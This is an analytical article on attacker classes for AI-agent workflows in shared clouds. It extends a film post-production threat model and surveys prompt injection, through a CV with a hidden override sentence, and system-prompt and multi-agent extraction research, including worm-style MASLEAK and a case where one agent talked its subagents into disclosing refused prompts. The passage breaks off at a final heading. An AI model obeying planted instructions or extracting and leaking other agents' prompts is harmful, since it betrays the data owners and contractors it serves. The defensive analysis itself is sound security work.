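# Internal, external and co-located attackers in systems that run AI agents

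## AI agents, workflows and shared clouds

Security engineers can sort attackers by where they attack from. Internal attackers work inside a business process, external attackers break in from a remote machine, and co-located attackers rent space on the same cloud hardware that the process uses. *Towards Secure and Leak-Free Workflows Using Microservice Isolation* (Miller, Mérindol and colleagues, University of Strasbourg, 2020) describes these three positions for companies that pass valuable data along a chain of contractors. The paper is about work done by employees and ordinary software. AI agents, programs built around a language model that can act without a person approving each action, can now do much of the same work, often on rented machines. How well the three positions still describe the danger depends on what changes when a language model does the work and on what the companies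 share with strangers.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model is an account of who might attack a system, what they could do to it and what its designers take on trust. Rescorla and Korver's *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (2003), a guide for people who write internet standards, centres its definition on what the attacker knows, how much computing power they have and how much of the system they already control. Designers use the model to state which threats concern them and which are out of scope. They need to exclude some threats because, as Rescorla and Korver point out, a determined attacker with enough resources can defeat nearly any system. Calling a system secure therefore means little without specifying which attackers it is meant to resist.

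Their main example is the internet. Designers of internet protocols generally assume that the computers at both ends of a connection are uncompromised, and that the attacker controls almost everything in between and can read, delete or alter any message, or forge a new one. Such a protocol can work very well on a hostile network, but it offers much less protection once the attacker has taken over one of the two computers, a case that Rescorla and Korver call extraordinarily difficult to defend against.

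A threat model should list the attackers and their abilities, the assets (the things worth protecting), and what the designers trust. Trusting a component means assuming that it behaves as specified and accepting that the defence may fail if it doesn't. For example, a bank that trusts its cloud provider in this sense has no protection against that provider.

All of this depends on a diagram of the system. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the web standards body, says to draw the components and data flows first, then look for threats to each one. It reports that the diagram is often the most critical part of the exercise. This is plausible because people rarely list threats to components missing from the diagram. For example, a diagram that shows four companies but omits the computers they rent has no obvious place for an attacker who rents the same computers.

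### A film and its contractors

The Strasbourg paper's example is a film in post-production. A studio owns the footage and hires other companies to add special effects, tune the colours, prepare the picture for high dynamic range (HDR, a wider span between dark and bright) and master the sound. Miller and colleagues call this a workflow, meaning a sequence of tasks that several independent parties carry out on an owner's data. Each participating organisation is an actor, in this case the studio and its four contractors.

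The studio sends the footage to the effects company, which sends its results to the colour company and the sound company. The colour company passes its version to the HDR company. The HDR company and the sound company then each return their work to the studio. Apart from that return, the footage never goes back to a company that has already worked on it. Some of the companies never deal with one another directly. For example, the sound company has no reason to send anything to the colour company.

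Miller and colleagues built a working version of this chain, using arbitrary data in place of the film. They split the effects company's job among three separate services, which made seven services in all. Each service could send two kinds of request to each of the six others, giving 84 possible combinations, of which the studio's policy permitted eight. For security purposes, a workflow can usefully be treated as a short list of permitted data movements, and a leak as any movement not on the list.

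The studio wants its film to stay within the chain. The contractors have their own secret tools and methods, which Miller and colleagues call business intelligence. The researchers assume that the companies will not deliberately bypass the agreed system, but they don't trust the individual workers inside those companies, who might leak something by accident or on purpose.

The paper uses "agents" for those workers, which a reader in 2026 will almost certainly take to mean language models. In the paper, an agent is any employee or fully automatic service. Here, "workflow agent" means whoever or whatever does an actor's task, such as a colourist, a script that converts file formats or a language model. "AI agent" means only a workflow agent that is a language model.

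Suppose that an AI agent does the work in every box. The studio's agent writes a brief and sends it with the footage. The effects company's agent reads the brief, opens the files, runs the rendering software and writes a note telling the colour company which shots still look too green. The colour company's agent reads that note and starts work. The arrows between the companies stay the same, but text now travels along each one with the pictures, and a language model at the other end reads it and acts on it. Human colourists also read notes, and a clever note can fool them. How easily a note can redirect an AI agent depends on how the agent works.

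### What an AI agent is made of

The programmer Simon Willison gives a short definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." (LLM stands for large language model.) In *Seven Years of Firecracker*, Brooker (2025), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, quotes this definition with approval and adds that most commercial agents are programs, mostly written in Python, that connect a model to some tools. Brooker builds small ones in under 30 lines of code.

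In outline, the loop begins when the program collects some text and sends it to the model. The model produces more text, which may include a request to use a tool, such as "open this file" or "search for this phrase". If it does, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program stops the loop.

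The model's context is everything it is given at one turn of the loop. This includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, any documents the agent has fetched, the output of its tools and messages from other agents. Memory is what the agent stores outside the context and can retrieve later, such as records of past sessions or a searchable collection of documents. Tools let the agent affect things beyond its own text by running code, querying databases, changing files and sending email. Many tools need credentials, which are secret keys or tokens the agent uses to prove that it has permission to use another service.

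The definition of an agentic system in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) includes memory, cooperation with other agents, and little or no human intervention between steps. The film chain with an AI agent in each box fits that definition well.

Each part adds something to protect and something to attack. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for controlling what agents may do, includes local files, credentials, stored memory and the outside services that the agent can reach among the assets to protect. It also includes the accuracy of what the tools report back and the logs that show what the agent did. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that every component of an agent gives attackers another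 way in. A web search tool, for example, puts text from strangers into the agent's context.

In conventional software, programmers fix the logic in advance. A program that adjusts colour, for example, does the same thing to a frame whatever the file's comment field contains. In an AI agent, Forough and colleagues point out, the model selects which tools to call and which tasks to delegate based on whatever is in its context. The context often also contains the limits on what the agent may do, written in plain language. Somebody who can add text to the context may therefore be able to change the agent's behaviour without stealing a password or altering any code.

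Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants text in what a model reads and the model treats that text as an instruction. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has steered a system they never had direct access to. When the text arrives inside a document or web page, as it does here, security specialists call the attack indirect prompt injection.

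David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The title of the December 2025 piece refers to SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by specifying which part of a query is the command and which part is data. A language model has no such internal division. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to give priority to the real instructions, or by marking outside text as untrusted. David C doubts that these measures will ever be a complete cure, and advises designers to restrict what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

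Some threat models now start from that advice. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) treats the tools and the program around the model as trusted and the model itself as untrusted. Its attacker "controls content, not code". They can write an email, a support ticket or a product description that the agent will read, hoping that it will then issue a refund to the wrong account or send out a secret. The old internet assumption that the computers at both ends are sound only partly fits this case, because nobody has tampered with the software but an outsider has chosen what one of the computers does next.

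### How customers share a cloud

The agents in the film chain need a computer to run on, and most companies use part of one that belongs to a cloud provider. This physical machine, or host, sits in a data centre and has far more processing power and memory than one small customer needs, so the provider divides it.

The hypervisor is the software that divides the host, presenting its processor, memory, storage and network connection as separate sets of virtual hardware. Each set supports a virtual machine. *Virtual Machine (VM)*, an entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a virtual machine as a complete stack of virtual hardware, an operating system and applications. From the inside, a virtual machine looks much like a dedicated computer, but two virtual machines on one host can belong to unrelated companies.

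A container is a lighter kind of partition. It gives an application its own separate view of the operating system, packaged with the files the application needs (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017, *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*). Containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, instead of each including a whole operating system. They therefore start quickly and need few resources to run in large numbers, but a program that "escapes" from its container may be able to reach other containers on the machine.

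A tenant is one of several customers on the same infrastructure. It can be a group of users who share a set of resources, as the staff of the effects company would, according to the definition in *Cloud computing* from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

Careful cloud providers use virtual machines to separate one tenant from another. One example is Amazon's Lambda service, which runs short pieces of customers' code on demand. *Firecracker* (2020) recounts that the first version of Lambda used containers to separate the functions of a single customer and virtual machines to separate different customers. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) explains that containers are fast and efficient but do not isolate customers from one another strongly. Virtual machines isolate them better but use more computing power, so Amazon later wrote Firecracker,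 software that creates very small virtual machines, to reduce that overhead.

Brooker explains why a virtual machine separates customers more strongly than an operating system kernel does. A kernel is large and offers programs many features, any of which might contain a flaw. The boundary around a virtual machine depends on hardware support and a much smaller piece of software, where less can go wrong. Providers don't have to separate customers this way, though, and a service that runs several customers' containers on one kernel relies on that kernel alone to keep them apart.

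Amazon isolates AI agents further. One agent may do many kinds of work for many customers, so AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, gives each session its own small virtual machine. A session can last up to eight hours, and the service destroys the virtual machine when the session ends. Anything that carries over to another session has to pass through an explicit channel, such as a memory service.

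The provider's control software creates virtual machines, places them on hosts and shuts them down. Whoever runs it has administrative power over every tenant's machines. Customers with many containers usually add an orchestrator, a program that decides which machine each container runs on and restarts containers that fail. The customer may control the orchestrator while the provider controls everything beneath it.

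The Strasbourg film chain had all of these layers. Miller and colleagues put each workflow agent in its own container and ran the containers on Google's cloud under Kubernetes, a widely used orchestrator that the studio controlled. The studio had two virtual machines to itself, and each contractor had one. The three effects agents therefore shared a virtual machine and were separated only by their containers. Google controlled the hypervisor, which separated the five companies from Google's other customers. None of the arrows in the film workflow, as drawn, pass through the hypervisor.

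## How attackers are classed by position

Miller and colleagues sort attackers by their relation to the workflow and to its deployment, meaning the machines, clouds and services the workflow runs on. In a film workflow, for example, the effects company belongs to the workflow, while Google's hypervisor belongs only to the deployment.

The paper describes three kinds of attacker:

- An **external attacker** is outside both the workflow and the deployment, and attacks from a remote location. They want the owner's data or the contractors' business intelligence.
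- A **co-located attacker** is also outside the workflow but has a place in the deployment, for example as a customer of one of the clouds that host it. They want the same things as an external attacker, from a position that "opens more exploit possibilities".
- A **malicious agent** is inside the workflow, as one of its workflow agents, and tries to leak the data out.

Someone in another country who guesses the sound company's password is an external attacker. Someone who rents a virtual machine on the same host as the sound company and tries to read the company's memory from there is a co-located attacker. A sound engineer who sends the film to a friend is a malicious agent.

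The malicious agent's stated goal covers only data, while the other two attackers also go after business intelligence. This looks like an oversight, because Miller and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that agents can put business intelligence at risk and that their system should stop them. They surely had in mind insiders like an effects artist who takes the company's rendering tools to a competitor, so the definition makes more sense if it covers both data and business intelligence.

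### Whom the model trusts

Miller and colleagues choose which attackers to consider based on whom they trust, which they sum up as "we trust everything but the agents". They treat the companies in the workflow and the cloud providers that host it as honest but curious, a standard term for parties that follow the agreed procedure but try to learn what they can from whatever they see.

The colour company, for example, will install the software the studio requires and won't secretly copy the footage to another server, but it might study the frames it receives to work out how the effects company made the smoke. This reverse engineering is easier for a company that both supplies a contractor's input and receives its output, because it can compare the two. None of the four film contractors is exposed in this way, but a contractor that does a single job for a single client always is. The contractors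 also trust the companies that send them data not to tamper with it.

The studio trusts its contractors as companies but does not trust the people who work for them. Miller and colleagues argue that contracts between businesses deter misconduct in the same way as employment rules and non-disclosure agreements, but with much higher stakes. The stronger reason seems to be practical. The studio's controls run on machines that the contractors set up, so if a contractor redirected the footage to an unprotected server, the studio would have no easy way to find out, and the system would no longer guarantee anything. The studio also trusts the cloud provider, even though it has administrative rights over the machines, because removing the need for that trust would take special hardware.

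One sentence in the paper describes the actors, meaning the companies, as malicious. It must mean the agents, since the summary of the trust assumptions a few paragraphs later describes the agents that way. The same error appears in the journal version, *Securing Workflows Using Microservices and Metagraphs* (Miller, Mérindol and colleagues, 2021), and in a doctoral thesis, *Securing Workflows* (Miller, 2022).

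The case of an honest company with an untrustworthy worker fits AI agents quite well. The colour company may intend to protect the film and still run an agent that follows an instruction hidden in a file. Under the Strasbourg assumptions, the studio can decide where the agent may send data without first establishing whether the agent is malicious.

### Two questions and four cells

Miller and colleagues sort attackers into three classes by asking whether the attacker is inside the workflow and, if not, whether the attacker is inside the deployment. Asking both questions about every attacker would give four classes.

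The question about the deployment should be whether the attacker is on infrastructure that separate parties share. Miller and colleagues allow a contractor to run its agents on its own machines instead of a cloud provider's. Those machines are part of the deployment because some of the workflow runs on them, but no one else rents space on them, so a co-located attacker has no way to get onto them.

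| | On shared infrastructure | Not on shared infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the workflow** | Malicious agent in a shared cloud | Malicious agent on a contractor's own site |
| **Outside the workflow** | Co-located attacker | External attacker |

The original paper has no separate name for the top right cell. Suppose the colour company runs its AI agent, or a tool server that carries out requests from agents, in its own building. If an attacker hijacks either one, the workflow will keep sending it footage, which it can try to pass to somebody else. The paper's definition of a malicious agent covers this case because it mentions only the workflow.

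The building does prevent a hijacked agent from spying on other companies through a shared processor, and it prevents a stranger from renting the machine next to the agent's. The studio also has no cloud provider to worry about at that point in the chain. It relies entirely on the colour company to keep the controls installed and working.

An agent in the top left cell, by contrast, is both an insider and a neighbour. A hostile agent at the effects company, for example, could have tried to attack the other two through the kernel all three shared and through the messages the workflow allowed it to send.

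A more serious problem is that the bottom left cell groups attackers who have very different amounts of control. A cloud engineer who controls the hypervisor and a customer who rents one small virtual machine are both outside the workflow and on the shared infrastructure. The engineer can read any memory that lacks special protection, but the customer has to find a flaw in the partition or a side channel (information that leaks through timing or resource use) before learning anything. Miller and colleagues can group them together without much harm because they trust the provider. Anyone who doesn't trust it needs to consider how much control the attacker has as well as where the attacker is.

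### How later lists divide the same attackers

Later researchers mostly do not trust the provider in that way. *SecFlow* (Soveizi and Turkmen, 2023), a design for software that manages workflows across several clouds, lists cloud providers and the workflow software itself among the possible attackers. Its external attackers include malicious customers of the same cloud. Tenants of the workflow software, who share a program but not necessarily a machine, form a separate class.

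Four lists of attackers from 2026 show how much the selection depends on what the writers want to protect. Forough and colleagues wrote theirs for a survey of hardware protections for AI agents. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a public draft from a US research organisation, is about checking what code is running in a cloud, whether or not AI is involved. In *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) asks what an organisation's records can prove after its agents have acted. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems that let users decide what an agent may do, and counted the adversaries each system's designers had assumed.

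| Source | Attackers | Added to the Strasbourg classes | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forough and colleagues | External attacker; compromised co-tenant; malicious infrastructure operator; compromised agent | The operator | Human employees |
| MITRE | Host operator; neighbouring tenant; tenant insider; external actor; attacker on industrial systems; provider's verification service | The operator, the verification service and the industrial attacker | Automated agents as a class |
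| Brömme | Internal threats; external threats; threats to the evidence infrastructure | Attacks on logs and audits | Co-located attackers |
| Michael and Roesner | Fallible agent (10 systems); third-party tools (6); external data only (2); agent provider (1); no threat model (6) | Tool makers and the agent's provider | Co-located attackers |

The counts in the last row add up to more than 21 because some systems assume several adversaries.

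MITRE's draft reverses the Strasbourg position on the cloud provider. It treats the hypervisor and the host's operating system as hostile, but still relies on the provider to stop people from physically tampering with the machines. In attestation, hardware produces cryptographic evidence of what code is running. Some customers let the cloud provider or the chip maker verify that evidence, and a dishonest verifier could approve a machine that should have failed. MITRE therefore counts the verification service as a possible attacker, unless the customer relies only on evidence rooted directly in the chip.

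The two lists about cloud hardware include the co-located attacker, but the two about agent behaviour omit it. The omission is reasonable for a permission system, because a rule that an agent must ask before sending email can't stop a co-located attacker from reading the agent's memory. But a company that took its whole threat model from the permission literature would miss this attacker. Some work on agents does include it. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of an autonomous agent, lists a malicious tenant who tries to break out of their own isolated space and reach another tenant's memory.

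Papers on AI agents divide external attackers into several classes. An outsider in the Strasbourg model has to break in, but an AI agent collects text and software from strangers. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and their tools, has separate classes for the ordinary outsider, the person who controls something the agent reads, the supplier of a corrupted component, and whoever takes over an outside service that the agent relies on. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) mainly considers two classes, attackers who control outside content and attackers who develop components such as tools and skills (packaged instructions and code that extend an agent). It assumes that neither has any access to the machine the agent runs on. The distinction is useful for defence because a company can inspect a component before installing it but can't inspect every web page in advance.

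The lists differ on who counts as an attacker inside the workflow. Brömme's internal threats come from agents, tools and the organisation's own users. Forough and colleagues consider only agents, which may be compromised or malicious from the start. MITRE's insider is a person with valid credentials who, for example, puts harmful code into the organisation's own software. An AI agent with permission to deploy software could do the same, though the draft doesn't discuss this.

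Brömme's third group is defined by its target, the logs, rather than by the attacker's position, since either an insider or an outsider could attack them. It is still worth listing because the agent under suspicion may also be the one that reports what happened.

### Skill, motive and privilege

The 2020 paper describes external and co-located attackers as "highly motivated and often technically skilled", but does not describe the malicious agent this way. The 2021 journal version omits the phrase and distinguishes attackers only by position. Miller's thesis restores the phrase.

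The 2021 wording is better. An attacker's position determines which parts of a system they can reach, and what they can do there depends on their skill. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is an external attacker and needs no technical training. A co-located attacker can easily rent a virtual machine, but extracting a secret from a neighbour's timing patterns is difficult. If a threat model defines external attackers as skilled, its readers may overlook attacks by amateurs.

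*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an attacker separately by position, knowledge of the system, goal, and persistence, which can mean a single attempt or a long campaign. The positions are an outsider who plants content, a user with legitimate but limited access, and somebody in the supply chain. They do not include an attacker co-located on the same host. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, similarly records the attacker's access, the channel that delivered the attack, and the attacker's objective in separate fields.

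Motive should have its own field because the Strasbourg goals are narrow. All three attackers want to get secrets out. The paper requires data to arrive complete and unaltered, so it does address message tampering, but none of its attackers aims to spoil the film or stop the studio from finishing it. Chu's attacker goals include altering an agent's behaviour and disrupting its work, which seem hard to leave out once agents can change files or issue refunds.

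MITRE's attacker on industrial systems is defined by its motive, so it doesn't fit into a list of positions. It is a state-sponsored or similarly capable group that wants to manipulate a physical process, such as the opening of a valve. The group could attack over the internet, rent a machine next to its target or recruit an employee. Knowing its aim helps a factory judge how much damage to expect, but not which boundary to strengthen.

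Privilege is what a system allows someone to do. Two agents at the same company and on the same machine can have very different privileges, if one can read a single folder and the other can approve payments. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists insiders with elevated authority as adversaries separately from malicious agents. MITRE has a separate entry for privileges but combines them for all six attackers, so the entry includes full control of the hypervisor, which a neighbouring tenant doesn't have.

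How strong an attacker is in a given position depends on the defences already in place. Forough and colleagues treat their four classes as levels of privilege, ranked from weakest to strongest, and place the compromised agent above the infrastructure operator. That order is hard to justify for an ordinary cloud, where the operator can read the unprotected memory of every customer on a host, while a compromised agent starts with only what the workflow has given it. The order makes more sense on the protected hardware that their survey is about, which keeps the operator out of the memory but still gives the agent access to the data inside.

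A more basic objection to sorting attackers this way is that a single attack can be both external and internal. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) avoids putting threats into exclusive "internal" or "external" categories. It records which part of the system an attack affects, which boundary it crosses and which security property it violates, and allows several answers to each. In one of its examples, hostile text comes in through a tool, corrupts the agent's reasoning, stays in its memory and later causes an unauthorised action, so "external" describes only how the attack begins. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise says that AI agents combine the characteristics of insiders and outsiders.

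This is a good reason not to give a whole attack a single label, but the positions still matter to the defender. In that example, an outsider wrote the text and an agent inside the workflow took the action. The defender needs to know both positions to see the options of filtering what comes in, restricting what the agent may do, or doing both.

### An employee, a vendor and a distant neighbour

A colourist who uploads a scene to a public folder by mistake is inside the workflow, but the Strasbourg definition of a malicious agent covers only those who try to leak data. The same paper's discussion of trust, however, gives accidental exposure as a reason for controlling agents. Brömme explicitly counts unintentional violations as internal threats, including those caused by bad configuration or by a model making things up. Ten systems in Michael and Roesner's review guard against a fallible agent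 without assuming malice.

It seems best to count the careless colourist as a malicious agent. The class then covers any workflow agent that acts against the owner or another company in the workflow, whether on purpose, because somebody has hijacked it or because it pursues its goal badly. It includes an AI agent that posts an unreleased scene on a public website to get quick feedback. The word "malicious" doesn't fit every member, but a rule that blocks uploads to public sites works the same way on all of them. Intent still matters when the studio tests its rules, because a deliberate leaker will search for gaps that a careless worker would only occasionally find by accident.

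The tool vendor is harder to classify. Suppose the sound company's AI agent uses another firm's software to transcribe dialogue. If the agent sends the recordings to the vendor's own server, that server receives the studio's data and does part of the sound company's task, so it is inside the workflow even if the diagram omits it. The server belongs in the top right cell if the vendor runs it on private machines. Sending recordings to the server is also a leak under the studio's rules, unless the studio has added it to the list of permitted destinations.

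If the sound company installs the vendor's software on its own computer instead, the software is inside the workflow and the vendor's staff are outside, but a dishonest vendor could still attack through the software. If the vendor only publishes a glossary of film terms that the agent looks up, the vendor is an outsider who supplies content.

Existing lists don't settle whether third-party tools are internal or external. Brömme counts tools as possible internal threats and manipulated tool outputs as external ones. Three of the systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed explicitly trust the makers of third-party tools, and six treat third-party tools as adversaries. A workable test is whether the workflow gives a party or component the owner's data or part of a task. The answer can differ between a vendor, its server and its code, so a threat model should list them separately.

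An attacker may also be a customer of the same cloud in another region, meaning a separate area where the provider keeps data centres. The Strasbourg test used two Google regions in the United States, one for the studio, effects and colour companies and the other for the HDR and sound companies. Suppose an attacker rents a machine from Google in Europe. Miller and colleagues give an attacker "located in one of the clouds" as their example of co-location, which would include this attacker and every other customer of Google's cloud. Under MITRE's definition, the neighbour has to be on the same physical host, so this attacker wouldn't count.

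Forough and colleagues fall somewhere in between. Their co-tenant is in the same cloud environment, but the attacks they mention, such as timing a processor's cache (its small store of recently used data), depend on shared hardware, so an attacker in Europe cannot use them against a processor in the United States. However, the European customer may share a login system and control software with the film companies, and a flaw in either could affect more than one region.

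A co-located attacker is someone outside the workflow who shares some of its infrastructure. The threat model needs to name that infrastructure, because an attacker can be co-located on one system and external to another. The customer in Europe is co-located with the film companies on Google's login system but external to the processors that handle the film. Moving the workflow to a host with no other customers would protect it from attackers who share its processors, but not from a flaw in the login system.

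## What attackers want: data, business intelligence and credentials

The Strasbourg model has two assets that attackers might want. One is the studio's data, in this case the film, and the other is each contractor's business intelligence, meaning its tools and methods. The studio fears that an agent will pass the film to someone unauthorised, or that an outsider will gain access to it. A contractor fears that the other companies, including the studio, will work out which operations it applied to the footage or which algorithms it used.

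Protecting one asset does not necessarily protect the other. The studio can list the routes its film may take and block the rest, but a contractor's method can leak along a permitted route, because finished work carries traces of how it was made. Miller and colleagues give another example, fully homomorphic encryption, which is a slow technique for computing on data that stays encrypted throughout. It would hide the film from whoever ran the machine, but not the machine's operations, so the contractor's method could still leak.

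### The same two assets in an AI agent

If an AI agent does the colour company's job, the studio's data includes the brief, the footage, any documents about the film that the agent retrieves, whatever it stores in memory about the job, and the finished shots.

The colour company's business intelligence includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the agent's tool definitions and skills. If the company has fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further on the company's own work, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) are also included. If the company uses several agents, so is the arrangement of which agent passes its output to which.

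Forough and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in their list of security goals. One goal covers prompts, retrieved documents and tool inputs, and another covers memory. A separate goal, "model confidentiality", covers weights, system prompts and other proprietary parts.

Some items belong partly to the studio and partly to the colour company. An agent's memory might contain a description of an unreleased scene, which the studio owns, next to a note on how to fix green skin tones, which the colour company owns. Fine-tuned weights are similar if the colour company trained them on the studio's footage, since a model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training data. It helps to ask who would lose if an item became public. Both companies would lose if either of these did, so neither should be able to release them alone.

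AI agents also keep these assets closer together than human workers did. A human colourist keeps the footage on a disk and most of the technique in their head, whereas an AI agent's context holds both the studio's brief and the colour company's instructions. An attacker who gets the agent to repeat its context may obtain both.

### Seeing both ends of a job

A client that can compare a contractor's input with its output can sometimes recover the contractor's whole method. Suppose the client sends film frames to a colour company whose method is a fixed rule that turns each colour into another. With 8 bits each for red, green and blue, there are about 16.8 million possible colours. The client could fit all of them into three 4K frames, slip those in with the film, and work out the whole rule from the returned frames without access to the company's software.

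A client that sends only genuine footage learns the rule only for the colours in the film, and even less if the colourist treats faces separately from the sky or adjusts each shot by eye. Miller and colleagues expect reverse engineering to take much more effort than simply having the data, and think it may sometimes be impossible. They suggest routing work between contractors through the studio, so that the contractors learn less about one another. But the studio then sees both ends of every job, and the contractors have to trust it not to study them.

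The AI counterpart is called model extraction. The attacker sends a model many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a second model to reproduce the relationship between them. The copy can behave much like the original even though the attacker has never seen the original's weights. According to a brief review in *IP Leakage Attacks Targeting LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), most early attacks targeted models that sort things into categories, and often used the confidence scores that came with each answer. Researchers had studied extraction less for models that generate text.

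Every customer of an AI service sees both ends, because the customer writes the question and reads the answer. Miller and colleagues, however, describe a company that sees both ends as a very specific case.

None of the three Strasbourg attacker classes includes a company in this position, because the model treats the companies as honest but curious. The studio's policy can't stop a curious company either, because the policy allows the company to receive the files it is studying. Miller and colleagues conclude that their design protects business intelligence, which is true for leaks out of the workflow but not for what the partners learn from one another inside it.

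### Asking an agent for its instructions

The easiest way to get a system prompt is to ask for it. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that does this systematically. The agent has 28 approaches that the researchers wrote, half of them single requests and half longer conversations. It scores each approach by its success rate so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln N / n), where N is the total number of attempts and n is the number that used this approach. The bonus grows while an approach goes unused, so the agent keeps testing alternatives instead of settling on the first one that works.

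Zheng and colleagues ran the agent on 41 models and reported a success rate of 100%. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they could not see the real prompts of most of these models and counted an extraction as successful if different attempts produced answers with similar meanings. Consistent answers can still be wrong. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one, however the agent phrased the question. A model might also give consistent, plausible descriptions of itself when it has no hidden prompt, which may well be the case for some models reached through a plain programming interface.

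The researchers graded the results more modestly, finding that only one model, Grok, gave the actual text of its prompt. Another 29% of the models gave detailed descriptions with specific rules, and 68% gave little beyond a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest.

Zheng and colleagues' tests with known prompts are better evidence. They gave prompts to four leading models of the time and scored how close in meaning the agent's extracted text was to the originals, with 1 being identical in meaning. The score does not measure the share of the text recovered. The average was 0.72 with no defence. Telling the models not to reveal their instructions reduced it to 0.68, although the score for Claude Opus 4.5 rose slightly. A much longer warning that described the known attacks reduced the average to 0.59. On Gemini CLI, a coding assistant whose real prompt is in its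 public source code, the agent scored 0.87.

In another test, the researchers asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for its system prompt, and it produced nearly 7,000 tokens of instructions (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). Its subagents, which handle parts of a job for the main agent, at first refused to give theirs, but the main agent persuaded them to. One of the extracted prompts closely matched text that other people had already recovered by taking apart the program's installation files. Even so, it is a concern for a workflow that one agent persuaded another to disclose something it had refused to disclose.

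A contractor should probably assume that a determined customer can learn the gist of its agent's instructions. The gist may be enough for a competitor or for a later attack. For example, if the prompt lists the exceptions to a safety rule, an attacker can learn which exception to claim.

### Recovering a whole team of agents

It is harder to extract information from a team of agents than from a single agent. The customer usually sends a request to the first agent and sees only the last agent's answer, and each agent in between sees only what its immediate predecessors produced. Techniques for extracting a single agent's prompt mostly fail on such teams. Wang and colleagues tried four of them, and none scored above 0.1 on an overall measure that runs from 0 to 1.

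Their own attack, MASLEAK, scored 0.74 in the same comparison. It borrows an idea from computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The customer's request contains text that each agent passes on to the next, together with whatever that agent has revealed about itself. Wang and colleagues write the chance of success for one secret as a product:

P(success) = P(the request reaches the agent) × P(the agent reveals the secret) × P(the secret survives to the final answer)

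If each of these has a probability of 0.9, the attack succeeds about 73% of the time. A defence that halves any one of them halves the attack's chance of success, so a developer who can't stop agents from revealing their prompts could still filter what the agents pass along.

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on 810 teams of three to six agents, which they generated for software, finance and medicine and ran on four language models. The attacker knew only each team's general purpose and typically needed fewer than ten requests.

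| What the attacker tried to recover | Average result, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|
| Number of agents | 0.94 to 0.99 (1 is perfect) |
| Wiring | 0.87 to 0.90 (1 is perfect) |
| System prompts, word for word | 52% to 72% |
| Task instructions, word for word | 60% to 80% |
| Tools | 35% to 71% |

Wang and colleagues' headline figure for prompts and task instructions is 87%, which is close to the average similarity score for GPT-4o, the model that leaked most. The attacker recovered only half of the system prompts word for word, but that is still a serious leak to someone outside the system.

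The researchers also attacked 20 applications on two commercial platforms, CrewAI and Coze, and on each platform they recovered a little over 60% of the system prompts word for word. They ran the CrewAI applications on their own machines and recruited doctoral students to write the Coze ones. The tests show that teams of agents built with these tools can leak, but not how well a company with secrets to protect would defend them. Results varied a lot between applications. The overall score was 1.0 for one that managed financial goals and 0.23 for one that wrote screenplays.

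Standard defences helped only a little. Reminding the agents of their real task, or marking the customer's text as data, cut exact recovery of system prompts from 62% to between 46% and 48%. Two detection methods missed 72% and 82% of attacks. Wang and colleagues think the defences fell short because they protect the input to a single agent, while MASLEAK spreads through messages between agents that already accept one another's output.

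An attacker can also infer which agents communicate with each other when no agent describes its own configuration. The attack in *CIA* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) relies on agents' tendency to echo work they have read. It gets the agents to carry their reasoning into the final answer, then compares each agent's text with every other's. Agents that use the same model on the same task write alike even if they haven't read each other's work, so the researchers train a program to separate this shared style from the similarities that indicate communication.

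Wu and colleagues measure success by the chance that their attack ranks a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5. The attack averaged 0.87 across three ways of designing teams and four sets of tasks, and peaked at 0.99. Without the step that removes the shared style, it did little better than guessing in most cases.

The peak is less remarkable than it looks because it comes from teams that averaged about three agents and three links. Three agents working in a fixed order can have at most three links, so almost every possible link existed, and the attacker had little left to infer after learning the order. Teams of seven agents with about nine links are a fairer test, and the score for them was 0.83.

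It is also unclear how valuable the wiring is as a trade secret. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that good wiring can take a lot of computing time and expert knowledge to design. But five agents in a fixed order have only ten possible links and therefore 1,024 possible wirings, and a competitor could search those with published design methods like the ones Wu and colleagues attacked. The prompts and tools seem much harder to reinvent. The wiring may be more valuable to somebody planning a second attack, because it shows which agent receives all the other agents' work.

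### A curious partner

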